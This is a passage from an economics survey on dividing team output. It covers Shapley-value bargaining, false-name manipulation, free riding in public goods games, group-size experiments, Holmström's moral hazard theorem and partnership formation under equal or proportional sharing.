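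The reviewer and the two coders can illustrate the simplest version, in which a refused proposer always leaves. If only the reviewer and one coder remain, whoever proposes can take all 60, because the other would get nothing by refusing, so each expects 30. With all three present, the reviewer can also take everything when it proposes, because the coders can produce nothing without it. A coder who proposes has to offer the reviewer and the other coder 30 each, since they expect that much if they refuse, and keeps nothing. Averaged over the three possible proposers, the reviewer gets (60 + 30 + 30)/3 = 40 and each coder gets 10.

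Other bargaining rules lead to different divisions. Serrano also describes a procedure by Motty Perry and Philip Reny in which anyone can make an offer at any time, and a coalition that agrees can leave immediately. This procedure leads to the core if the core is non-empty for the whole group and for every smaller group. So the case for the Shapley value as a prediction depends on how hard it is for a few agents to leave with their own deal.

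A team might reasonably want to support a member who is ill and currently adds nothing, but the null-player axiom excludes any such solidarity. Béal, Rémila and Solal (2013) compare the Shapley value with alternatives such as equal division and the "solidarity value", each of which can be characterised partly by what it pays to certain special players. Without an enforceable agreement, self-interested agents will not support a member who adds nothing, because they can produce v(N) without that member and so gain by leaving as soon as it receives anything. For the same reason, a division that pays a null player is never in the core.

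Symmetry can look unfair because it gives equal shares to agents who add the same amount to coalitions, whatever they brought. In the ice cream example, the Shapley value is 250 grams for the child with $3 and 375 grams for each of the others, although one brought $5 and the other $4. The equal shares can be defended because the extra dollar never buys more ice cream. Replacing one of these two children with the other doesn't change which pack a group can buy. If bringing the extra dollar was a sacrifice, the model should include it as a cost. It should also include the cost of effort, which v(S) leaves out.

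The efficiency axiom requires the payoffs to add up to v(N), the value all the agents produce as one team. Unless the game is superadditive, the agents may produce more in several separate teams, so the name "efficiency" can be misleading, as Serrano points out. The usual remedy is to apply the division rule within each team that forms.

### False names

All these rules assume that everyone knows who the agents are. On the internet, one agent can register under several names. Suppose a task worth 60 needs two agents, so each gets 30 under the Shapley value. If one of them has two skills that the task requires, it can register each skill under a separate name. There now seem to be three agents, all indispensable, so each name gets 20. The agent with two names has raised its payoff from 30 to 40 without contributing anything more.

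This example comes, with different units, from Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, in *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments*. The least core and the nucleolus give the same payoffs in both situations, so the trick works against them too. Any rule that pays out the full value and gives equal payoffs to agents who add the same to every coalition has to pay 30 each when two agents appear and 20 each when three appear, so the manipulator still gains. Yokoo and colleagues conclude that no such rule can be proof against false names.

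Voting is another example. Suppose three parties have 48, 48 and 4 seats, and a bill needs 51 votes. Any two of them can pass it, so each has a Shapley value of one third. If the smallest party splits into four parties with one seat each, each of the four has a value of 0.1, by Serrano's calculation, so together they have 0.4, up from one third.

*Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) proves that when the large players in a vote can all split, their combined Shapley value is at most twice their combined share of the votes. This bound applies only to the group's total, so one player can still gain at another's expense.

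Agents can also gain by merging, as Yokoo and colleagues show with the reviewer-and-coders game. If the two coders pretend to be one agent, the reviewer cannot do without that agent. The coders' total payoff then rises from 20 to 30 under the Shapley value and from 0 to 30 under the nucleolus. In these examples, an agent gains by splitting when its skills are all needed together, and agents gain by merging when they could replace each other.

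One remedy is to divide the payoff among skills instead of agents. Each skill counts as a separate player, and an agent collects the payoffs of all the skills it declares. The agent with two of the three required skills then gets 40 whether it uses one name or two, and agents gain nothing by colluding. This avoids the impossibility result by giving up equal payoffs for agents who add the same value to every coalition. The other agent is just as indispensable but gets 20.

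Agents may still hide skills. Suppose one agent can do the work of either coder. Under the Shapley value applied to skills, it gets 10 for each of its two coding skills, or 20 in total. If it declares only one of them, it gets 30, because that skill appears indispensable.

Yokoo and colleagues therefore define an "anonymity-proof core", which divides the value among skills according to a core division and also requires that no agent can gain by declaring fewer skills. In the reviewer-and-coders game, the only rule that qualifies gives the reviewer all 60 whenever any coding skill is present. Even an honest coder with a single skill and no competitors gets nothing, since paying it would reward others for pretending to be in its position. In some games no rule meets all the conditions, although a relaxed version that tolerates some blocking always exists. Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues later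 extended the Shapley value to open environments of this kind in *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value* (2008).

The difficulty of finding a profitable manipulation may also offer some protection. Yokoo and colleagues prove that deciding whether an agent can gain from false names under the Shapley value is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But this result concerns the hardest cases and gives little protection in ordinary ones. In experiments with weighted voting, *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) found that splitting was easy in practice for moderately large weights.

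The problem has since come up in paying people for data. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) proves that no rule can both pay every registered name its exact Shapley value and prevent data providers from gaining by registering several times. A platform can avoid this trade-off if it can check who its participants are, for example by admitting only registered companies.

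## Free riding inside a team

The rules for dividing v(S) assume that every member does its part. Suppose now that a team's membership is fixed and its members share the product equally, but no contract can force any of them to work.

In the running example, suppose working costs an agent 6, and an idle member neither helps nor gets in the way, so the product depends only on how many members work. In a trio, an agent whose two partners work adds 30 by working. Its one-third share of that is 10, which exceeds the cost, so it works. In the full team, an agent whose three partners work adds only 16. Its one-quarter share of that is 4, so it does better by idling. The other three keep working, since each would save 6 by stopping but its share would fall by 7.5, and the team produces 60 instead of 76.

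After costs, the three workers keep 9 each and the idler keeps 15, for a total of 42. If they had split into a trio and a lone agent, the trio would have kept 14 each and the lone agent 4, for a total of 46. The full team would have kept the most, 52, if everyone had worked, but with one idler it keeps less than the trio and lone agent would. In the convex variant, where the full team produces 100, the fourth worker adds 40 and gets back 10, which is more than the cost of working, so nobody gains by idling while the others work.

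### The public goods game and the return per head

Economists study this temptation with the public goods game. A public good benefits every member of a group, including those who did not contribute to it. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (Hauert and McAvoy, 2024) describes the linear version of the game before modifying it. In the linear version, each of n members contributes either one unit or nothing, and an organiser multiplies the total by r and splits it equally among all n members. If k members contribute, everyone receives rk/n, so each contributor ends up with one unit less than each free rider.

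Each unit contributed adds r to the pot and returns r/n to its contributor. Economists call r/n the marginal per capita return. Contributing benefits the individual if r exceeds n and the group if r exceeds 1. If r lies between 1 and n, self-interested members contribute nothing, although all would be better off if everyone contributed.

For example, suppose the multiplier r is 3 and the team has n = 5 members. If everyone contributes, each member gains 2. A member that keeps its unit while the other four contribute gains 12/5 = 2.4. Each unit contributed returns only 0.6 to each member, whatever the others do, so every member keeps its unit and nobody gains anything. In a pair with the same multiplier, the return per head is 1.5 and both members contribute. If r is fixed, each new member lowers the return per head. A larger team can have a stronger incentive to contribute only if the multiplier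 grows. It might grow with the number of members or with the number of contributors, and these have different effects.

### Synergy from size

Suppose the multiplier on each contribution grows with team size n, however many other members contribute. A simple formula is r(n) = a·nᵍ, where a sets the scale and g measures how fast the multiplier grows. The return per head is then r(n)/n = a·nᵍ⁻¹, which falls as the team grows if g is below 1, stays at a if g equals 1, and rises if g is above 1.

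| Multiplier r(n) | Value per head if all contribute (n = 4, 9, 16) | Return per head (n = 4, 9, 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 2·n^0.5 | 4, 6, 8 | 1.00, 0.67, 0.50 |
| 0.6·n | 2.4, 5.4, 9.6 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 |
| 0.4·n^1.5 | 3.2, 10.8, 25.6 | 0.80, 1.20, 1.60 |

When everyone contributes, value per head rises with team size in every row. The total product is a·n¹⁺ᵍ, which is convex in the sense defined earlier, so the core is non-empty and the members of a smaller team would welcome newcomers under equal sharing. But in the top row, each member of a team of nine would get back only 0.67 from contributing its own unit, so nobody contributes. Each would do better working alone, where a unit produces 2. Convexity therefore removes the reason to leave a team whose members all work, but doesn't ensure that they will work.

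In the bottom row, the return per head is 0.98 for six members and 1.06 for seven, so contributing becomes the better choice from n = 7. This takes very strong synergy. For g to be above 1, doubling the team must more than double what each contribution produces. With g = 1.5, doubling the team multiplies that output by 2.8, and a unit that yields 1.1 in a pair yields 7.4 in a team of seven.

In *When is bigger better?*, a review of how helping behaviour evolves in animals and people, Powers and Lehmann (2016) doubt that even a constant return to extra help is common in nature. A second meerkat on lookout is unlikely to double the chance of spotting a predator. Yeast cells make an enzyme that turns sucrose into glucose for every cell nearby, but their growth rises only as the 0.15 power of the glucose concentration. Other tasks show synergy at first and saturation later. A few bark beetles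 cannot overcome a tree's resin, but a large swarm can, and beyond some point more beetles make no difference. In such cases the return per member rises and then falls, so the incentive to help is greatest in medium-sized groups.

Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2022), in *Group-size dependent synergy in heterogeneous populations*, simulated what happens when larger groups have higher multipliers. They placed 5,000 players on a random network where each had six neighbours on average. Each player belonged to one group centred on itself and one centred on each neighbour, so groups differed in size. Players compared payoffs with a neighbour and tended to copy the neighbour if it had done better, without calculating the return per head.

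When all groups had the same multiplier, the smallest groups cooperated most. Lee and colleagues then let the multiplier rise with group size up to eleven members. They kept its average over all groups the same, so any difference came from how the multiplier varied with size. The largest groups then cooperated most, and cooperation rose in the population as a whole. When only groups close to eleven members had a high multiplier, cooperators survived at almost half the average multiplier they had needed with a uniform one. Giving small groups the higher multiplier brought no clear gain, probably because they cooperate fairly readily without it.

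The simulation supports the formula only loosely. In one version, the multiplier rose with the square root of one less than the group's size, so the return per head fell as groups grew beyond two, yet larger groups still cooperated more. Each player made the same choice in all its groups, and cooperators could survive by clustering on the network. A separate team of agents who each weigh their own payoff has neither feature.

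### Synergy from contributions

The multiplier can also depend on how many members contribute. In *Synergy and Discounting of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Hauert, Michor and colleagues, 2006), each contributor pays a cost c. The first contributor produces a benefit b, the second b·w, the third b·w², and so on, and the group of n shares the total equally. Each further contributor produces more than the one before if w is above 1, and less if w is below 1. Setting w = 1 gives the linear game with r = b/c.

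A member deciding whether to contribute can ask what its own contribution would add. If k others contribute, it would be number k + 1, and it would add b·wᵏ to the total and get back one nth of that. The gain from switching to contributing is therefore

(b/n)·wᵏ − c.

This gain rises steadily with k when w is above 1 and falls when w is below 1, so its sign at the two extremes (k = 0 and k = n − 1) determines the outcome.

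| A lone contributor gets back | The last to contribute gets back | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less than c | Less than c | Nobody contributes |
| More than c | Less than c | Some contribute and the rest free ride |
| More than c | More than c | Everybody contributes |
| Less than c | More than c | Either everybody contributes or nobody does |

The top row is the familiar dilemma. Hauert and colleagues illustrate the row below it with two drivers stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Each would prefer that the other shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. With b = 6, c = 1, w = 0.8 and five members, a lone contributor gets back 1.2, which is more than c, and a second would get back 0.96, which is less, so exactly one member contributes.

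The case in the bottom row requires w above 1. For example, with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 1.2, an agent that contributes alone in a team of five gets back 0.6 from its own contribution, which is less than the cost of 1. It would get back 0.86 if two others contributed and 1.04 if three did, so it gains by contributing only if at least three of the four others do. In a team of twenty, it gains only if at least 11 of the 19 others contribute.

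| Team size | Others who must contribute | Share of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| 8 | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| 12 | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| 20 | 11 of 19 | 58% |
| 40 | 15 of 39 | 38% |

As a team grows, a contributor always needs more partners, but the share of the team needed rises and then falls. It rises at first because the benefit is split among more members, and falls later because the compounding of w outweighs that split. This fall depends on w staying at 1.2 indefinitely, which means that in a team of twenty the last contributor adds about 96 to the total, while the first adds 3. If the benefits saturate, as Powers and Lehmann expect, the compounding stops and the share may never fall.

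Synergy of this kind turns a dilemma into a coordination problem. In a dilemma, a member that promises to contribute has a reason to break the promise even if it trusts everyone else. In the team of five with w = 1.2, a member that expects the others to contribute wants to contribute too, so if the others believe its promise, it has a reason to keep it. An agreement then needs no enforcement, but the members need confidence in each other, because everybody idling is also stable. The trio in the running example has the same structure if working costs 6, because an agent's own work earns it 10 if both partners work, 6.7 if one does and 3.3 if neither does.

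An agent can earn more by contributing, even though free riders always earn more than the contributors on their team. If four members of the team of five contribute, the fifth earns 3.22 by free riding, while each contributor earns 2.22. If the fifth also contributes, everyone earns 3.46, so a self-interested agent contributes. An agent that copies its most successful team-mate, or that mainly wants to stay ahead of the others, keeps free riding. Hauert and McAvoy call a switch to free riding in such a case an act of spite, because it lowers the switcher's earnings and lowers the others' even more.

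Hauert and McAvoy replace the compounding by a multiplier that rises in a straight line with the number of contributors, from r₁ when there is one to rₙ when everybody contributes. If r₁ is below n and 2rₙ − r₁ is above n, contributing pays once more than

k* = (n − 1)(n − r₁) / (2(rₙ − r₁))

of the others contribute. The convex variant of the running example fits this model exactly. With a cost of 6, the first worker's 10 gives r₁ = 1.67 and the full team's 100, for a total cost of 24, gives r₄ = 4.17. The formula then gives k* = 1.4, so an agent in the full team works if at least two of the others do. If the average of r₁ and rₙ equals n, the threshold is always a quarter of the other members. For such a team, a few reliable contributors may be enough to bring in everyone else.

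### Do large groups fail?

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups fail to provide public goods that small groups would provide, because each member's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows, until contributing is no longer worthwhile. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and Heinrich (2019) give democracy as a modern example, since it needs many citizens to vote and inform themselves, and each gains very little from the effort.

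Olson's argument from a shrinking share is right whenever the return per head falls with size, as it does if r is constant or g is below 1. It does not apply to goods such as a warning cry, a published proof or a piece of free software, because the return per head stays the same as the number of users grows.

Peña and Nöldeke (2018), in *Group size effects in social evolution*, ask what group size does on its own when the payoffs depend only on how many members contribute. They imagine a large population in which a share x are cooperators, who always contribute. Groups of n form at random, and the share of cooperators grows whenever they earn more on average than free riders. If d_k is the gain from switching to cooperation when k others cooperate, the average gain in groups of n is

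gₙ(x) = Σ C(n − 1, k) xᵏ (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ d_k

where C(n − 1, k) counts the ways of choosing which k of the others cooperate. The share x stops changing where gₙ(x) = 0. Such a level is stable if the gain turns negative above it, so that the population returns after a small disturbance. It is unstable if the gain turns positive above it. An unstable level works as a threshold, since cooperation spreads if it starts above that level and shrinks if it starts below.

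Peña and Nöldeke prove that when groups grow, the share of cooperators falls at every one of these levels, stable and unstable, provided that the number of levels stays the same. The proof rests on an identity that links neighbouring group sizes:

gₙ(x) = gₙ₊₁(x) − (x/n)·g′ₙ₊₁(x).

At a stable level x for groups of n + 1, the gain is zero and its slope is negative, so the identity makes gₙ(x) positive. Cooperation is therefore still favored at x in groups of n, and their stable level is higher. At an unstable level x, the slope is positive, so gₙ(x) is negative. The share of cooperators still falls at x in the smaller groups, so their threshold is also higher. In a larger group, a given share of cooperators puts more cooperators around each player, so a smaller share produces the same situation.

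In the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer, like the lone shoveller, is enough to secure a benefit for everybody. The stable share of volunteers falls so much as groups grow that larger groups fail more often, even though each member's benefit does not shrink. If the benefit adds 2 to each member's payoff and volunteering subtracts 1 from the volunteer's, the stable share is 50% in pairs, 16% in groups of five and 7% in groups of ten. The chance that nobody volunteers rises from 25% to 42% and then 46%.

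The fall in the unstable level helps cooperation, because a smaller share of cooperators is enough to get it started. In one of Peña and Nöldeke's examples, three contributors secure a benefit of 5 for every member, at a cost of 1 to each contributor. In groups of five, the unstable level is 24% and the stable level is 76%. These fall to 20% and 63% in groups of six, and to about 4% and 11% in groups of thirty. The average number of contributors at the stable level falls much less than their share, from 3.8 in groups of five to about 3.4 in groups of thirty.

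Increasing the team's size can also remove both levels at once. Suppose each member gains 2.8 if at least four contribute, and each contributor gives up 1. A member gains from contributing only when exactly three others contribute, so contributing is worthwhile only if the chance of this exceeds 1/2.8, or 35.7%. In groups of five, this chance reaches 42.2% when three-quarters of the population cooperates, so cooperation can survive at a stable level of about 86%. In groups of six, the chance never exceeds 34.6%, whatever the share of cooperators, so cooperation disappears, even though the extra member takes nothing from the others and the task still needs only four contributors.

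### When members split the benefit

A team that shares its product equally is less favourable than these examples, because each newcomer also takes part of the benefit. Peña and Nöldeke show that the stable level then falls further. The threshold may fall by less, or even rise, because the smaller benefit for each contributor works against the pure effect of size. Their example is a task that needs three contributors, where each contribution costs 1 and the whole group splits the total benefit.

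| Total benefit | Threshold, groups of 4 → 5 | Stable level, groups of 4 → 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31% → 29% | 92% → 71% |
| 14 | 40% → 42% | 88% → 58% |

With a total of 20, cooperation is still slightly easier to start in the larger group. With a total of 14, it is harder to start and settles at a lower level, as Olson would have expected. The teams in the running example also divide a fixed sum, so growth helps them only if the total rises enough to make up for the extra shares.

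Members may also not know in advance whether they will work well together. Some basketball clubs that combined star players won championships, and others did not. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games*, model this uncertainty by giving each group synergy with probability p and diminishing returns otherwise. The factor w is 1 + δ in groups with synergy and 1 − δ in the rest.

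Depending on the parameters, the population has one of five outcomes, four of which are those in Hauert and colleagues' model. In the fifth, the population settles at either full cooperation or a mixture of cooperators and free riders, depending on where it starts. Cooperation can do better than in the linear game even when p is below one half, because the benefits of synergy grow without limit as contributors join, while diminishing returns can only reduce the value of a further contribution towards zero.

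Zhu and colleagues find that cooperation does well in small groups, badly in medium-sized ones and well again in large ones. For example, with r = 5, p = 0.3, δ = 0.4 and half the population cooperating, a contributor gets back an average of 1.47 per unit in a group of three, 0.82 in a group of ten and 1.29 in a group of fifteen. The recovery comes from the few groups with synergy, where w = 1.4 compounds over many contributors. This recovery has the same weakness as the falling share in Hauert and colleagues' model, since real benefits would level off long before that point.

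### Experiments with assigned groups

Laboratory experiments can separately vary the number of members and the return per head, which usually change together outside the laboratory. In the usual design, participants receive tokens in each round and can either keep a token for a fixed payment or put it into a group account that pays every member. A contributed token pays each member less than a kept token pays its owner (a return per head below 1), so a participant who wants only money should keep every token.

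Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of four and ten in which each member received either 0.30 or 0.75 for every unit anyone contributed. People contributed more when this return was higher. Larger groups contributed less if the return fell as the group grew, which is the case Olson described. For example, four people with a return of 0.75 and ten with a return of 0.30 have the same multiplier, r = 3, but the larger group divides it among more people. When the return stayed the same, the groups of ten did no worse than the groups of four, and if anything slightly better.

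Ten people is still a small group, so Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. Each student had 50 tokens in each of ten rounds, and a token was worth one cent if kept. Paying so many people in cash would have cost too much, so in 77 of the experiments students instead earned up to three extra points on a course grade. In those experiments they made their choices over several days, and anyone who missed a round counted as contributing nothing.

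With a return of 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 contributed more on average than groups of 4 and 10. With a return of 0.75, size made no clear difference. In the large groups, contributions were similar at returns of 0.30 and 0.75 but lower at 0.03. Groups of 40 contributed even more in three experiments that paid cash instead of course credit, so the use of course credit does not explain the result. Still, by the last round, 35% to 40% of the students in the groups of 100 contributed nothing, while 15% to 20% contributed everything.

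These results contradict the simplest version of Olson's claim, but the design favours large groups. Keeping the return per head at 0.30 means raising the multiplier from 1.2 in a group of four to 30 in a group of 100, which is synergy from size with g = 1. Isaac and colleagues calculate that if everyone contributes instead of nobody, each member gains 10 cents a round in a group of four and $14.50 in a group of 100. At a return of 0.30, contributors cover their own costs once four people contribute, which is everyone in a group of four but only 4% of a group of 100.

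*An Explanation of (First Round) Contributions in Public-Good Experiments* turns this into a rule and tests it on 5,220 participants in groups of up to 100. The rule relates first-round contributions to the gap between the actual return per head and 1/n, the lowest return at which contributing still benefits a group of n people. With a return of 0.30, the gap is 0.05 for four people, 0.20 for ten, 0.275 for forty and 0.29 for a hundred, so going from four to ten should matter a lot and going from forty to a hundred hardly at all. With a return of 0.75, the gap is already 0.50 for four people, so group size should matter less.

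Barcelo and Capraro (2014), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, tested whether the rising multiplier was responsible. They recruited people online and had them decide only once, so nobody could be trying to influence later rounds. In a public goods game with a return of 0.5, people in groups of forty contributed more than people in groups of four. In a version of the prisoners' dilemma, each player could pay 10 cents to create 30 cents for the other players to split. Full cooperation gained each player 20 cents at any group size, and people in groups of eleven cooperated less than people in pairs. The stakes were tiny, each condition had fewer than 80 people, and the evidence for the decline in cooperation with group size was much weaker than for the rise. Still, the results are consistent with each other, since larger groups cooperated more only where size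 also raised the possible gain.

The effect of group size on cooperation depends on the return to contributing. *Cooperation in Small Groups* (Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton, 2013) confirmed that groups of eight contribute more than groups of four when the return is 0.30, with a difference of 12% in the opening round. When the return was 0.75, the effect reversed, and pairs cooperated most. Since a larger group always has more to gain at a fixed return, something else must make cooperation harder in larger groups, and its effect appears when the return is high enough for small groups to do well.

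Expectations about what others will contribute are a likely explanation. Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if and only if others do. Li and Noussair (2025), in *Conditional cooperation and group size*, call this the most common behaviour in social dilemmas. For such people, even the linear game is partly a coordination problem. Gächter and Marino Fages separately measured how much people would contribute for each amount that others might give, and how much they expected others to give. They attribute most of the differences in contributions between games with different group sizes and returns to these expectations. A team might raise contributions by letting members see early that others are working, without changing anyone's pay.

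Members who don't trust each other can try to change the rules, for instance by agreeing on penalties for free riders. In earlier experiments, small groups cooperated more when they could set up such an institution. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, found that institutions almost never formed in groups of eight or twelve rather than four. An institution that stops free riding is itself a public good, and each member would rather stay outside it and let the others bind themselves.

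## How the pay rule limits team size

Members free ride under equal sharing because each gets back only part of what it adds. Changing how the team splits the product cannot fully solve this. Holmström (1982) proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that if nobody can verify individual effort and the members share out everything they produce, no sharing rule leads self-interested members to choose the efficient amount of effort.

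### Sharing out the whole product

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives the proof in detail. Two or more members each choose an effort level, which they can vary by any small amount. More effort always raises output, though never at an increasing rate. Each member cares only about its pay minus the cost of its effort. Effort levels are efficient if they maximize output minus everyone's costs. Only total output is visible, so a sharing rule can base each member's pay only on that total. The shares may be unequal or negative and may jump at some level of output, but they must add up to the output.

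At the efficient effort levels, a member's last bit of effort costs it as much as that effort adds to output. Suppose one member works slightly less and output falls by $1. The member saves about $1 in effort, so its pay must fall by at least $1 to deter it. Nobody knows who slacked, so the rule must cut everyone's pay by at least that much. In a team of ten, total pay must therefore fall by at least $10, although the team has only $1 less to pay out. A rule that always pays out the whole product cannot sustain efficient effort in any team of more than one.

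The running example breaks some of the theorem's assumptions, since its members either work or idle, but the same counting argument applies. If working costs each member 6, then deterring all four from idling requires every member's pay to fall by at least 6 when one of them idles, or 24 in total. But output falls by only 16, from 76 to 60, so no division of it, however unequal, gets all four to work. In a trio, output falls by 30 when one member idles, which is more than the 18 needed.

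Holmström's remedy is to stop paying the members the full output when it falls short. In Border's version, each member gets a bonus that exceeds its cost of effort if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing otherwise. In the running example, the contract could pay each member 19 if the team produces 76 and nothing if it produces less. A member whose partners work earns 13 after costs by working and nothing by idling. When the team falls short, the 60 it produces has to go to an outsider. If the members had to destroy it, they would be tempted to abandon the contract and share it.

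However, the outsider then profits if the team fails. It could secretly offer one member 20 to idle and keep 40 for itself, and the member would rather have 20 than 13. Everyone idling is also an equilibrium, because a member who expects a partner to idle would earn nothing by working.

Another difficulty is that the contract also punishes a team that worked hard but was unlucky. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, shows that Holmström's remedy does not work in general when members dislike risk. He finds that a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one randomly chosen member when output is low, can achieve efficient effort in more cases than any other contract that pays out the whole product. It can get around the theorem because the gamble hurts every risk-averse member, even if no money leaves the team.

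Slacking is also harder to tell apart from bad luck in a large team. The output lost to one idler is noticeable in a team of four, but in a team of a hundred it looks much like an ordinary bad month. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, find that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when the employer sees only joint output, and that US survey data fit this prediction.

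### Pay by effort and equal pay

If somebody can measure what each member does, the theorem no longer applies and the team can pay for effort directly. *Non-Cooperative Dynamics of Multi-Agent Teams* (Axtell, 2002) compares pay rules in a team with strong synergy. Each of N members has e units of time and spends x of them working. Output is X², where X is the members' total effort, so doubling the effort quadruples the output. One of Axtell's examples is software agents that pool their money to buy from a seller who gives quantity discounts.

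Members value both income and leisure, and each has the utility

(income)^θ · (e − x)^(1−θ)

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much it cares about income.

If pay is proportional to effort, a member gets the fraction x/X of the output X², so its income is xX. It raises its effort until the gain from a little more income equals the loss from a little less leisure, which gives

θ(1/x + 1/X) = (1 − θ)/(e − x).

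When all members are identical, X = Nx, and solving for x gives the equilibrium effort

x = θe(N + 1)/(N + θ).

Under equal sharing, each member's income is X²/N whatever it contributes. The condition becomes 2θ/X = (1 − θ)/(e − x), and equilibrium effort is

x = 2θe/(2θ + (1 − θ)N).

As the team grows, effort under proportional pay falls only as far as θe, while effort under equal sharing falls towards zero. The results below are for θ = 0.5 and e = 1.

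| Members | Effort, proportional pay | Utility, proportional pay | Effort, equal sharing | Utility, equal sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 1.03 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 0.52 | 1.43 | 0.11 | 0.42 |

Under proportional pay, members keep gaining as the team grows, but under equal sharing their utility peaks at a team size of four. The synergy persists at any size, since doubling total effort always quadruples output. Beyond four members, however, the loss from free riding outweighs the gain from adding another member. In an equal-sharing team of 21 or more, each member is worse off than it would be alone.

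For other values of θ, the same calculation gives a peak at 2/(1 − θ) members, so agents who care more about income do best in larger teams. The peak is at ten members if θ is 0.8. At the peak, each member works exactly half as much as it would alone.

Proportional pay does not remove free riding completely. At every team size, members would do best if each put in an effort of 0.67, but in a team of sixteen each puts in only 0.52. Because of the increasing returns, one member's effort also makes the others' effort more productive, and proportional pay does not reward that member for this.

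### Teams that grow and fall apart

Axtell points out that in a football team it is hard to say how much each player contributed to a win, so purely proportional pay is unusual. He therefore considers a mixed rule that divides part of the team's output in proportion to effort and the rest equally. According to *On surplus-sharing in partnerships* (2016), investment and professional-service partnerships commonly use agreements of this kind.

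He also asks whether effort would return to equilibrium after a small disturbance if each member responds in every period to what the others did in the previous one. Under equal sharing with θ = 0.5, a member cuts its effort by a third of any rise in the others' total. Suppose every member of a trio works 0.03 above the equilibrium. Each sees the others' total rise by 0.06 and responds by working 0.02 below the equilibrium, so the swings shrink. In a team of five, the same disturbance raises the others' total by 0.12, and each member responds by working 0.04 below, so the swings grow. The threshold is 2/(1 − θ) members, which is four in this case and is also the size at which utility peaks.

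Axtell's conclusion that teams under any mixed rule have a maximum stable size, beyond which effort never settles, looks too strong for identical members. With θ = 0.5, a maximum appears only if less than a third of the pay is proportional to effort. The swings in effort also depend on everyone adjusting at once. If the members of an equal-sharing team take turns to adjust, their efforts settle at any size, though at the low levels in the table.

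Axtell then simulated a million agents with values of θ spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every agent starts alone. In each period, randomly selected agents work out their best effort given what their team did in the last period, and compare staying on that team with joining a randomly chosen one. An agent can join any team that offers it more utility, and it ignores how its arrival affects the others. Successful teams therefore attract newcomers, outgrow their stable size, decline and eventually disappear.

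No team lasts, but the distribution of team sizes soon stops changing, with many small teams and a few very large ones. Axtell thinks the best argument for the model is that its results resemble data on business firms. This resemblance is fairly weak evidence that free riding causes the pattern, because other processes of growth and decline also produce many small firms and a few very large ones.

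### Partnerships that can refuse newcomers

In Axtell's simulation, newcomers choose their team, but real teams can often turn them away. *Partnerships* (Farrell and Scotchmer, 1988) studies which teams form when members must agree to work together. In its model, partners divide output equally and each has a fixed ability, so effort plays no role.

Equal sharing makes it easy to predict which partnerships will form, because all members of a team get the same amount and so rank it equally highly. The partnerships can be found by picking the team with the highest value per head, setting its members aside, and repeating with the remaining agents. The resulting division is stable because members of the first team cannot do better elsewhere, and members of the second could do better only by recruiting someone from the first, who would refuse. The same argument applies to each later team. Farrell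 and Scotchmer show that such a stable division always exists and is unique except when there are ties.

In the running example, this method forms the trio first and leaves the fourth agent alone, for a total of 70 instead of 76.

Equal sharing also makes the trio stable, though it reduces the total payoff by 6. The outsider can no longer tempt two members away by accepting a smaller share, because all three would have to receive 20, which is what the members already get.

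Splitting earnings equally wastes more potential output when agents differ in ability. Suppose one agent earns 10 alone, another earns 2 alone, and together they would earn 18. An equal split would give them 9 each, so the abler agent refuses to team up, and they earn 12 in total instead of 18. If they split the 18 in proportion to ability, they would get 15 and 3, and both would earn more than they do alone.

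*Coalition Formation with Heterogeneous Agents* (Castañeda Álvarez, 2021) reviews a general model in which a team's output is the sum of its members' abilities multiplied by a factor that grows with the team's size. Suppose the factor is 1 for a single agent and 1.5, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.1 for teams of two to five. Five agents have abilities of 10, 8, 4, 3 and 2. If each team splits its output equally, the top two agents form a pair and get 13.5 each, because adding the third would lower their shares to 13.2. The other three then form a trio.

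| Ability | Equal sharing (a pair and a trio) | Proportional to ability (all five together) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.5 | 21.0 |
| 8 | 13.5 | 16.8 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Total | 43.2 | 56.7 |

Under equal sharing, the more able agents keep their teams small because they subsidise the others. Proportional sharing raises the total by almost a third but leaves the weakest agent worse off.

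Partnerships also sort people by ability. The best team takes the most able people down to some cut-off, the next team takes the most able of the rest, and so on. If ability is spread evenly over the population, more able people form larger partnerships, because a given gap between the weakest member and the average matters less when the average is high. The best teams can therefore accept members who are further below their average.

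Castañeda Álvarez proves that under proportional sharing the only stable outcome is a single team of all agents. Each agent receives its own ability times the size factor, so it always prefers a larger team and does not care how able its partners are. If team size is capped, all teams except perhaps one reach the cap, and each can have any mix of abilities.

This result relies on a size factor that keeps growing as the team grows. In the running example the agents are identical, so proportional sharing is the same as equal sharing, and the trio still refuses the fourth agent. Proportional pay prevents differences in ability from keeping teams small, but it does not help when a larger team produces less per member. It also requires a measure of ability that everyone accepts.

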